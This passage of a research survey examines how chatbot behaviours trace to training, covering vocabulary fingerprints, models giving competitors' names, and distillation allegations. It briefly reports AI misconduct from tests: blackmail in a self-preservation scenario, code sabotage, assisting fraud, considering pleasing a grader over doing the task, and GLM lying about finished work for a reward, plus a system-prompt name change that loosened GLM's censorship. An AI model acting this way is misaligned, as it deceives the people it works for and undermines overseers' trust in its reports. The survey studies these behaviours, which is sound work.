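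Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. This result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures by leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

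### The claim about evil AI in fiction

Anthropic's public explanation went further than these experiments. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company wrote that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The press stated this more firmly. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, reported that Anthropic thought it had found the reason in fictional stories online.

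The experiments show that adding good stories reduces blackmail, but not that bad stories caused it. Good stories might also reduce blackmail that came from training in skills, or from novels in which desperate people blackmail each other. Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious than the post on X, writing that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

A direct test of Anthropic's claim would mean removing the suspected text, repeating the pretraining and running the blackmail scenario again. Anthropic hasn't published such a test, and it would be very expensive for a model the size of Opus 4. The closest evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, whose small models made fewer misaligned choices when trained without most text about AI. This result makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it for Claude.

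"Text that portrays AI as evil" also covers several kinds of document that a filter could separate, such as research papers, news articles and novels. To decide which documents to leave out or balance with others, developers need to know whether one kind matters more. They can't learn this from the name test, which shows only that the model behaves differently under other names, not where it learned to do so.

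Anthropic may not need the answer in practice, because it has found training that reduces the behaviour whatever its source. But the claim matters to people who write about AI, some of whom may now wonder whether to stop, though the published evidence gives them little reason to. In Anthropic's own experiments, a modest amount of the right training outweighed whatever the model had learned from the web.

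### An instruction to Grok

A chatbot's strange habits can come from its system prompt rather than its training. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. The company said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to add checks on changes to them.

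The timing suggested that the episode did not come from a political slant in the training data, though it could have looked that way from outside. A slant from training normally arrives with a new version of a model, while Grok's replies changed within a day and returned to normal about as quickly. The topic was also very narrow, and it came up even when users had asked about something else. Training can produce such a fixation too, as the goblins show, but it builds up over many training steps and doesn't go away when someone edits a text file.

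Developers can check whether a prompt caused a behavior much more easily than whether training data did. They can run the same model on the same questions with the old prompt and the new one, and any consistent difference must come from the prompt. The Nerdy personality was harder to analyze because a prompt and a reward both encouraged the same style. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4, but the increase in GPT-5.5 showed that the prompt had been only part of the cause.

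Outsiders can sometimes run the same check because some companies now publish their prompts, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. In the Grok case, they also had to trust xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised, because questioning the chatbot can't show whether the company authorised it.

### Privileged access and selective publication

Developers can use their access to training to find behaviour that an outsider would be very unlikely to discover by chatting with the finished model. OpenAI could look up the scores that individual rollouts had received from one reward. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during training and had another Claude model summarise them. In roughly one in a thousand training episodes, the model considered pleasing a grader by doing something other than what the task was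 meant to elicit.

Access to training data doesn't always lead to an explanation, though. The same system card notes that when users ask Opus 4.8 about contested political questions, its answers can shift towards the view most associated with the language of the request. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier commercial models and linked it to state media. Anthropic could look for the cause in its own training data, but the system card describes the shift without explaining it.

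Companies also choose which investigations to publish, and unsolved or embarrassing cases may be less likely to appear. The goblins were funny and mostly harmless, and Anthropic disclosed the effect of the business training together with a model that no longer had it. The Opus 4.8 system card has a section on Andon Labs' tests, in which the model's conduct had improved. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the model that invented competitors' quotes, has no such section. There could be an ordinary reason, such as the timing of the tests, but readers who relied only on system cards would have seen the improvement and could easily have missed the relapse.

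Outside reviewers have started to examine system cards. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian research centre compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Such a review can identify a missing method or number, but it can't uncover an investigation that a company never mentioned.

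The explanations themselves may be subject to a milder bias, because a company is more comfortable blaming the internet than its own rewards. But OpenAI blamed its own rewards for both the goblins and the flattery, and Anthropic blamed its own training for the dishonesty of Opus 4.7, so the bias doesn't decide every case. Those admissions are more credible because they reflect badly on the companies that made them. The claim about evil AI in fiction doesn't have that advantage, and it has the least direct evidence.

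The more common weakness is a lack of controls. Developers investigate to fix a product, so they reasonably try several remedies at once, but then nobody can tell which one worked. Kutasov and colleagues did better by comparing models trained with and without particular datasets, though most of those models were smaller than Opus 4, and the team notes that the methods might work differently at other companies. Such comparisons don't require repeating all of training. OpenAI could put a small model through the same reinforcement learning twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often the two versions mention goblins.

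## Measurements of vocabulary and style in chatbot output

People outside AI companies can collect thousands of chatbot answers and count the words and stylistic features in them, even though they can't inspect the rewards or data used in training. These counts are good evidence that chatbots differ in style, but much weaker evidence about which data caused the differences.

### Telling five chatbots apart

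For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each chatbot, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. To find out which features distinguished the chatbots' answers, they altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

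| Change to the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words put in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters put in random order | 39.1% |
| Everything removed except formatting | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is evidently enough to identify most answers, since accuracy stayed high when the words were out of order. But a Chinese translation contains hardly any of the original words, so the chatbots must also differ in what they choose to say and how much detail they give. Summaries lose most of that detail, which probably explains the larger drop. (A classifier trained only on ordinary answers would probably do worse on paraphrased ones.)

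Sun and colleagues also ran two experiments on how fine-tuning affects a model's style. They fine-tuned the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same conversations written by ChatGPT, and a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would score 50%. They then fine-tuned one copy of a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on answers from Llama's chat version and another on answers from Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. So fine-tuning on another model's replies can pass on that model's style and hide most of the difference between two base models.

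### Similarity between newer models

The leading companies' chatbots are still easy to tell apart. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models which company's model had written each text, without giving them any examples. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from any of the other eight. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason for the lower accuracy, and some Chinese models do get mistaken for Claude or GPT. A simpler explanation is that Opus 5.5 has probably seen far less text labelled as the work of the smaller companies.

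In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) distinguished eight model families with 81% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 56% after they paraphrased the answers and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Sun and colleagues reported 97.1%, but the 2026 study used more candidates, a simpler classifier and fewer than 800 answers per model, so its lower accuracy isn't evidence that models have converged.

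The evidence of convergence is better for the content of short answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the one-word answers of 105 models. After supervised fine-tuning, the share of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers that matched the most common choice among all the models rose from 23% to 54%, partly because the model had learned to answer questions at all.

Models can become more alike and still be easy to distinguish, because a classifier combines many small differences. Suppose two models differ on *n* independent features of style, each by *d* standard deviations. The best possible accuracy is then

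Φ(*d*√*n* / 2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. With *d* = 0.4, one feature gives 58% accuracy and a hundred give 98%. If the models then became twice as similar on every feature, accuracy would still be 84%.

Styles also change from one generation to the next. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka (2026) compared texts by six models from 2024 with texts that six models from 2026 wrote from the same prompts. The two groups differed in style, but so did the models within each group. Among the 2026 models, contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words.

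### The rise of "delve"

The best-studied habit of chatbots is their frequent use of certain words in scientific writing, above all "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, counted words in 26.7 million biomedical abstracts from the PubMed database. "Delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in the first months of 2024, nearly 70 times as often.

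Words come into fashion without any help from chatbots, so Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared each word's use with its earlier trend. If *p* is the share of 2024 abstracts that contain a word, and *q* is the share expected from its use in 2021 and 2022, then

excess ratio = *p* / *q*  excess gap = *p* − *q*

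"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. For common words, the difference between the actual and expected share of abstracts is more useful than the ratio. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that authors had used a chatbot on at least 5.2% of all the abstracts. Combining many such words raised this minimum to 13.5%.

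Chatbots are the most likely cause, because nearly all the new words concerned style, while the words that became much more common during the pandemic concerned subject matter, such as "remdesivir". But the method can't distinguish authors who used a chatbot from those who had picked up its vocabulary by reading.

Juzek and Ward had GPT-3.5 write roughly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. The table gives uses per million words in those abstracts, in a repeat of the test with GPT-4o mini, and in four collections of text.

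| Word | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | PubMed | arXiv abstracts | Mostly news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183 | 23 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163 | 316 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60 | 1,049 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

"Delves" was much rarer in the newer model, while "underscores" was 17 times as common. OpenAI may have acted to reduce the use of "delve", or its raters may have tired of the word. The prompts also differed slightly, since only GPT-4o mini was told it was a world-leading scientist.

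### Pretraining text and fine-tuning examples

The table is evidence against the simplest explanation, which is that ChatGPT uses "delves" as often as its pretraining text did. A model asked for an abstract should imitate abstracts, and real ones hardly ever contained the word. However, Juzek and Ward couldn't see OpenAI's data, and they still suspect that training text plays some part despite their negative result.

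Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. The base version used "underscore" as a verb 4 times per million words, and the chat version used it 125 times. Both versions had the same pretraining, so most of this difference must come from post-training.

Llama's post-training included both example conversations and preference training, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Juzek and Ward think preference training is the likelier cause of the overused words, partly because nobody had linked example conversations to them. This is a weak reason, since Sun and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a style from examples alone.

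Fine-tuning examples may also explain a later case. When *The One-Word Census* asked OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word, the base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 tries, but the model began choosing it after supervised fine-tuning. The word was rare in the fine-tuning data, apart from 21 times when an imaginary random-word tool returned it. It is unclear whether those examples caused the habit, and the smaller OLMo 3 7B never chose the word at any stage. Testing this explanation properly for "delve" would require OpenAI's example conversations, which aren't public.

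### Raters' preferences and regional English

Companies pay people to compare replies, and a slight preference for certain words could have a large effect. In the standard theory of preference training, a wording that wins a share *P* of comparisons becomes more common as follows:

new odds = old odds × [*P* / (1 − *P*)]^(1/β)

β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a wording wins 52.4% of comparisons and β is 0.05, its odds rise almost sevenfold.

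Juzek and Ward tested twice whether people prefer text containing the words that chatbots overuse. In 2024 they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts written by GPT-3.5, one with the overused words and one without. The raters had no significant preference overall, but when "delve" was in the first sentence of one abstract, they preferred the other. Some raters may already have associated "delve" with chatbots, and forcing GPT-3.5 to include particular words may also have made the abstracts worse.

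The 2025 study recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. This time Llama wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract, and raters compared one with many of the suspect words to one with few. Excluding careless raters left 4,039 judgments, 52.4% of which favoured the version with more of the words.

That result is less certain than the reported significance test suggests, because the test treats every judgment as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs and there were only 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested its estimate against zero instead of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. If the true share were 50%, chance would produce a gap at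 least that large about one time in eight.

The second experiment also can't explain "delve" itself, because the researchers removed every version that contained it or any of 20 other notorious words. The remaining versions may have differed in sentence structure as well as vocabulary. If people preferred suspect words in general, the rater hypothesis would be more plausible, but nobody has shown that the people who rated ChatGPT's replies liked "delve".

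A more specific version of the hypothesis, which drew press attention in 2024, is that "delve" is common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where some raters live. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, but most of those samples contain only about a million words. If "delves" were as frequent in them as in the mostly news collection, each sample would include it about once, so only a very large regional difference would show up.

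The 2025 experiment does not help here either, because it had no raters from richer countries for comparison. If raters do favour these words, the reason could be their age or the task rather than their dialect. People skimming unfamiliar text for low pay may take an impressive word as a sign of quality.

### "Not X, but Y" and the em dash

The evidence that preference data encourages a habit is stronger for the Mandarin construction "not X, but Y". *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in answers from five commercial models as in human writing. Of 307 sampled uses, 53% were correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested X.

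They then looked at five families of open models. The construction was more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five, and more common again after preference training in the two families where they could check. In the public preference data for two of Ai2's models, the share of answers containing it was higher among preferred answers than among rejected ones, by 14.7% for Tülu 3 and 26.5% for OLMo 2. They also tested five reward models, which are programs that score replies for training. Three of them tended to score "not X, but Y" higher than "Y, not X", even when the contrast was unnecessary.

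The evidence is consistent, but Peng and colleagues describe it as observational, and they didn't retrain a model without the construction. Ten of the 12 open models also used the construction less than people do. The same stages may have had a stronger effect in commercial models, but their training data isn't available to check.

The cause of chatbots' em dash use is less clear. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured rates from zero in Meta's Llama models to 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1. A small sample of published essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg proposes that models learn from web text in Markdown, a simple formatting language, to mark boundaries with dashes, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

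The large differences between companies in em dash use are consistent with post-training playing a role. The evidence for the Markdown part of the explanation is thin. It rests on a Llama base model that wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, a rate well below the human average, and the chat version of that model wrote none. An increase from base model to chat model would be more relevant evidence, but the companies whose chatbots use many em dashes mostly keep their base models private.

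### Why a fingerprint points to a model

A fingerprint here means a pattern of style stable enough to identify a model. Anyone can collect thousands of answers labelled by model and train a classifier on them. To identify a dataset in the same way, researchers would need answers from many models with known training data, preferably models that differed only in that data.

Models trained on the same data can also have different fingerprints. Modarres and colleagues cite work that distinguished models differing only in their random starting parameters or the order of their training data. Conversely, the two models that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned on ChatGPT's conversations became hard to tell apart despite their different pretraining data. A fingerprint may therefore reflect the last data a model trained on much more than the trillions of tokens before it.

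Fingerprints can sometimes identify a model's teacher. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tested. But resemblance doesn't show which model learned from which. When Sun and colleagues left ChatGPT out of the training set and made the classifier choose among other models, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 came out after ChatGPT, so it can't have been the teacher. Phi-4 was trained on a lot of synthetic text and had probably learned from ChatGPT or a similar model.

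### AI-written text on the web

Chatbot style now also reaches new models through ordinary web text. Kobak and colleagues' minimum estimate of 13.5% amounts to over 200,000 biomedical papers a year, and the change isn't limited to English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that a Korean word for "mere" appeared in 11 times as many abstracts in 2026 as expected from its earlier trend.

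Published text doesn't accurately show what chatbots write, because people edit it. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became rarer in preprint abstracts soon after people pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant" kept rising. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) shows that in MDPI journals, "delve" fell from 0.3% of abstracts in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025, while "underscore" rose from 1.6% to 2.5%. New training data will therefore contain more of the chatbot habits that readers haven't noticed.

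A new model that overuses "underscore" could have learned the word from its own raters, another chatbot's replies, web pages that a chatbot wrote, or people who had adopted the word. A developer who avoids training directly on ChatGPT's replies could still end up with a chatbot that sounds like ChatGPT. Comparing the model's output with recent human writing would also understate the overuse, because much of that writing now overuses the word too. Juzek and Ward avoided this problem by using abstracts from 2020.

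## Surveys of chatbots that give another model's name

Chatbots sometimes name a competitor's product when asked what they are. In January 2026, users noticed that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes this as "a signal that the model was trained on data from Anthropic". That may be right about Kimi, but many chatbots give wrong names, and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) is only one possible reason.

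### How often chatbots get their name wrong

In a 2026 survey of 190 models, a researcher asked each model eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, French, Spanish and Vietnamese). Each question was asked five times per language, which gave 320 answers per model. The researcher used no system prompt, so the models couldn't get their names from one.

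Most of the models ran on other companies' computers, and some of those hosts add hidden instructions. To detect them, the researcher sent the word "hi" and checked how many tokens the host counted. A count above ten suggested that the host had added text. Of 238 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, 180 had at least one host that passed this check. The researcher ran another ten open models separately. GPT-4o mini extracted the name from each answer, and a name counted as wrong if it didn't match the model's official family.

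About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. A wrong name appeared in about 8% of all answers but in less than 1% of the median model's answers, so a small number of models must account for most of the mistakes.

The 60% figure depends heavily on the number of questions. A model that gives a wrong name only 0.3% of the time still has a good chance of doing so at least once in 320 answers:

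1 − 0.997³²⁰ ≈ 62%

An earlier survey collected only 56 answers per model and found wrong names from 38 of 102 models (37%), even though it also counted names in the models' written reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, with a wrong name in 77% of its answers. Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name in 39% and sometimes introduced itself as Claude when the user had only written "hi".

### One name or many

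Some models that often give a wrong name nearly always give the same one. In the larger survey, Kimi K2, its September update and K2.5 named Claude in about 95% to 100% of their wrong answers. Ai2's OLMo Instruct models named ChatGPT with similar consistency. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but it gave more than a dozen different ones, and the most common made up less than half of the total.

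OLMo 3 Instruct is a useful check because its public training data includes replies from GPT-4.1, so the wrong name it gives, ChatGPT, matches a known source. But ChatGPT is also the assistant that many people write about first, and OLMo might have picked up the name without those replies. Claude is a less obvious default, so Kimi's consistency in giving that name is somewhat better evidence of a particular source.

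Wrong names also varied by language, and were least common in English and most common in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave them only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models gave them often in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Developers probably write most of their identity training in one or two languages, and it carries over imperfectly to the others. Where it is weak, a model may rely on how text in that language usually describes AI assistants.

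That would explain some of Claude's mistakes. When asked in Chinese which company developed it, a Claude model said it was Qwen, from Alibaba Cloud. When asked in Russian what model it was, Claude said DeepSeek-V3. An OpenAI model also called itself Google Assistant in French, and a Mistral model said in Japanese that its name was Bing. If a wrong name were proof of distillation, Claude's answers would prove that Anthropic trained it on Qwen and DeepSeek.

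### Four possible causes

The main explanations predict different patterns, although more than one can apply to the same model.

| Cause | Names we would expect | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another chatbot's replies | Mostly the teacher's name | The model shares the teacher's phrasing and habits |
| Chatbot conversations in web text | Names common in text from that language and period | Unrelated models make the same mistake |
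| Weak identity training | Many different names | The model accepts names that users suggest, even invented ones |
| A host that forwards requests to another model | The name of the model that really answered | The whole reply fits that model, and the mistake disappears when someone runs the original model on their own computer |

Weak identity training often combines with one of the first two causes. If a model has had too little training on its own name, other training data determines which name it gives. A developer who distils another chatbot can also replace that chatbot's name throughout the training replies, so a correct name doesn't rule out distillation. A wrong name may only mean that the developer was careless.

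A model might call itself by another chatbot's name without having trained on any of that chatbot's replies. Betley and colleagues trained models on details of Hitler's biography that never mentioned him by name, and the models identified as Hitler. A chatbot trained to be polite, careful and helpful might similarly call itself Claude because web text describes Claude that way.

The survey's author tested how easily models accept a suggested name by asking each one "Are you X?" for up to ten real assistants and three invented ones, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. The invented names show how often a model agrees with any suggestion. Models accepted Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama, so a general tendency to say yes can't explain the results.

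There is some evidence that hosts swap models, which makes forwarding more plausible. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, researchers at the German laboratory CISPA bought access to "Gemini-2.5" through unofficial resellers. It answered 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the model on Google's own service. Counting tokens wouldn't necessarily detect a swap like this.

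Developers may also forward requests to another company's model. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented the replies as Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to some customers who used outside coding tools. Both companies allegedly kept some of these exchanges as training data, so a user could see Claude's name at first because Claude wrote the reply, and later because the developer's own model was trained on Claude's replies.

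The survey compared how often Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong name on different hosts. The rates were similar on Anthropic's own service, whether reached directly or through OpenRouter, and on Amazon's. On Google's service, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often, but Sonnet 4.6 did not. The reason is unknown.

### Giving Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 another name

After users reported that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had called themselves Claude, a research team tested whether the two had learned more than the name. The team compared them with five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Without changing the models themselves, the team added one line to each system prompt, such as "You are Claude". If a model had learned Claude as a separate persona, as it could under the persona selection model, this line should change its behaviour.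 Otherwise, the line should change only the name the model gives.

On 17 July 2026, with an empty system prompt, K3 said it was Claude in 4 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% to 69%. When the team repeated the test on 20 July, K3 called itself Kimi in all 10 runs, and none of 40 answers across four repeated conditions named Claude. If the rate had still been 40%, K3 would have given ten correct answers in a row only about 0.6% of the time.

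Moonshot had probably changed something on its servers. It could have added a hidden instruction, updated the model or, if Anthropic's allegation is right, stopped forwarding some requests. The team's results don't show which of these happened, and nobody can now repeat the first test on the same system.

Most models accept another model's name when they are given it. In 29 of 38 pairings of model and name, the model adopted the name at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten runs, but K3 accepted the name Claude in only five of ten, even though it had used that name without being asked.

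GLM called itself GLM in all ten runs with an empty system prompt, but giving it another name changed its behaviour. The team asked six factual questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. GLM gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time when given the name Claude. Describing its developer as a Western laboratory, without naming Claude, raised the figure to between 62% and 81%, while describing a laboratory in Beijing raised it only to 27%. Most of the change therefore seems to depend on which country's rules GLM treats as applying to it, not on anything particular to Claude.

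Among the other Chinese models, Qwen3 235B gave no uncensored answers under any name. Moonshot's service blocked 40 of 48 requests before they reached K3, so the test showed little about K3 itself.

GLM also seemed at first to become more honest when it answered as Claude. The team gave it five scenarios in which lying would earn a reward. In one, a hiring manager asks whether it has finished summarising a document and will hire only candidates who say yes. GLM lied in 63% to 69% of its answers with no system prompt, and in 22% when it answered as Claude.

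But GLM lied about as rarely under other names. It lied 20% to 40% of the time when called ChatGPT, GLM or just a helpful assistant. A system prompt containing only the date lowered the rate to 43%. Much of the improvement therefore came from having any system prompt, and most of the rest came from giving the model the role of an assistant. Without these controls, the team could easily have concluded that GLM had inherited Claude's honesty. K3 lied in at most 1% of its answers with or without Claude's name.

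### Whether the models sound like Claude

The team also counted a few stylistic habits in the answers to the honesty scenarios. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained each one.

| Model | "with you", as in "I want to be direct with you" | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM, no prompt | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
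| GLM as Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| K3, no prompt | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| K3 as Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

GLM has clearly learned something about how Claude writes, but it imitates Claude inaccurately. When answering as Claude, it used "I appreciate" and em dashes far more often than Sonnet 4.6 did. It may have learned from older versions of Claude or from people's descriptions and imitations of Claude. The comparison is only exploratory because the team chose these features by hand.

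K3's style hardly changed with the name, and its default style wasn't much like Sonnet's either. This is some evidence that forwarding doesn't explain its claims to be Claude. If 40% of K3's answers had come from Sonnet 4.6, at least about 35% of all answers would have contained "with you" (0.4 × 88%), and at most 60% could have contained an em dash. The actual figures were 11% and 95%. However, Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded most requests to its Opus models, which may write differently. A host could also forward identity questions and honesty scenarios at different rates.

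K3's answers to personality questionnaires were statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6's on seven of eight traits. GLM matched Sonnet almost as well, so these similarities may reflect a manner that most well-trained assistants share rather than distillation.

### Greenblatt's probes

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 at about the same time and also found that it claimed to be Claude. A Qwen model and a GPT model, which he included for comparison, never did so in 48 answers. K3's claims depended strongly on the wording of the question, and most came in response to a single phrasing. The 40% rate may therefore reflect the choice of question as much as the model.

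Greenblatt also wrote the start of K3's reply and let the model continue. K3 then produced dated version labels for Claude, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Real Claude models never give these labels when they describe themselves, so forwarding requests to a real Claude model doesn't explain them well, and K3 can't have copied them from Claude's ordinary self-descriptions. Software uses such labels to request a particular model, so K3 could have learned them from public code or from stored records of exchanges with Claude, which a company that distilled Claude might well have.

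In its hidden reasoning, K3 mentioned OpenAI as a company it should avoid naming as its creator three times as often as it mentioned Anthropic. Chatbots have long misidentified themselves as ChatGPT, and Moonshot may have trained K3 specifically against that mistake. If so, K3 could have called itself Claude partly because Moonshot had suppressed the more common wrong answer. Greenblatt found that K3's descriptions of its values were similar to Claude's, but the style of its hidden reasoning was closer to that of OpenAI's models.

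### The distillation allegations

Anthropic has evidence of distillation that doesn't depend on what any chatbot calls itself. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The evidence included IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

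None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. In September, Anthropic gave larger figures, attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days of June and July. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

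On 22 July, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's Fable model to create K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

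The joke is a weaker defence than it seems. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June, which would leave about five weeks. A developer can add another model's replies late in post-training without starting again. Xia's argument also applies only to Fable, whereas Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mostly concerns Opus models.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation and summary, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers criticised the lack of evidence. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and cites the allegations to support export controls. Still, the accusations are detailed, and account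 records are much more direct evidence than a chatbot's answer to "Who are you?".

Even if Anthropic is right about the exchanges, they don't explain which models use Claude's name. Anthropic attributes over six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet the Qwen model Greenblatt tested never claimed to be Claude, though it may have been an older version. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 gave its own name in every run with an empty prompt, despite the allegations against the company. The campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and an answer about fixing a program is unlikely to include Claude's name.

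A wrong name is stronger evidence of distillation if it rarely appears without distillation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of models distilled from Claude consistently use its name, and so do 15% of other models. Seeing the name then multiplies the odds of distillation by four. If distillation had seemed 25% likely, it would now be 57% likely, which is far from proof. Nobody has measured the real percentages. Researchers could start by training copies of an open model with and without Claude's replies, then asking each copy its name.

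### Writing a model's identity

Developers usually correct wrong names with more training data. Marin, an open project whose contributors include developers at Stanford, has published the short conversations it wrote for a model called Marin's Latest MoE. They cover ten aspects of identity, such as the model's name, who trained it and who maintains it. The users include a journalist checking a fact, a student with a school project and someone who insists that the model is Gemini. The reply to the last user is a denial that includes the right name and developer.

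The dataset also teaches the model to distinguish its developer from the company that hosts it. When asked who is serving the chat, it should reply that it doesn't know and shouldn't guess. It gives the same kind of reply to questions about its release date or details of its architecture. A chatbot without such examples might make up an answer or repeat one from another model's documentation.

Unusually, some of the replies discuss distillation. The model learns to acknowledge that its training data includes material derived from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, while still giving its own name. It also learns to credit NVIDIA and Ai2 without claiming that either trained it. This is more informative than replacing one name with another, but the model is still repeating what its developers wrote, so if they had left out a source, its answer would probably leave it out too.

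Some of the examples don't quite answer the question. When one user asks whether the organisation hosting the model also develops it, the reply lists the people who maintain it. Training on such replies could teach the model to respond to any question about its origins with a stock sentence, even one that doesn't answer the question. Developers would also need to test the trained model in several languages, since Qwen2.5 always gives its name correctly in Chinese but often gets it wrong in Korean.

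## Tests of whether a given text was in the training data

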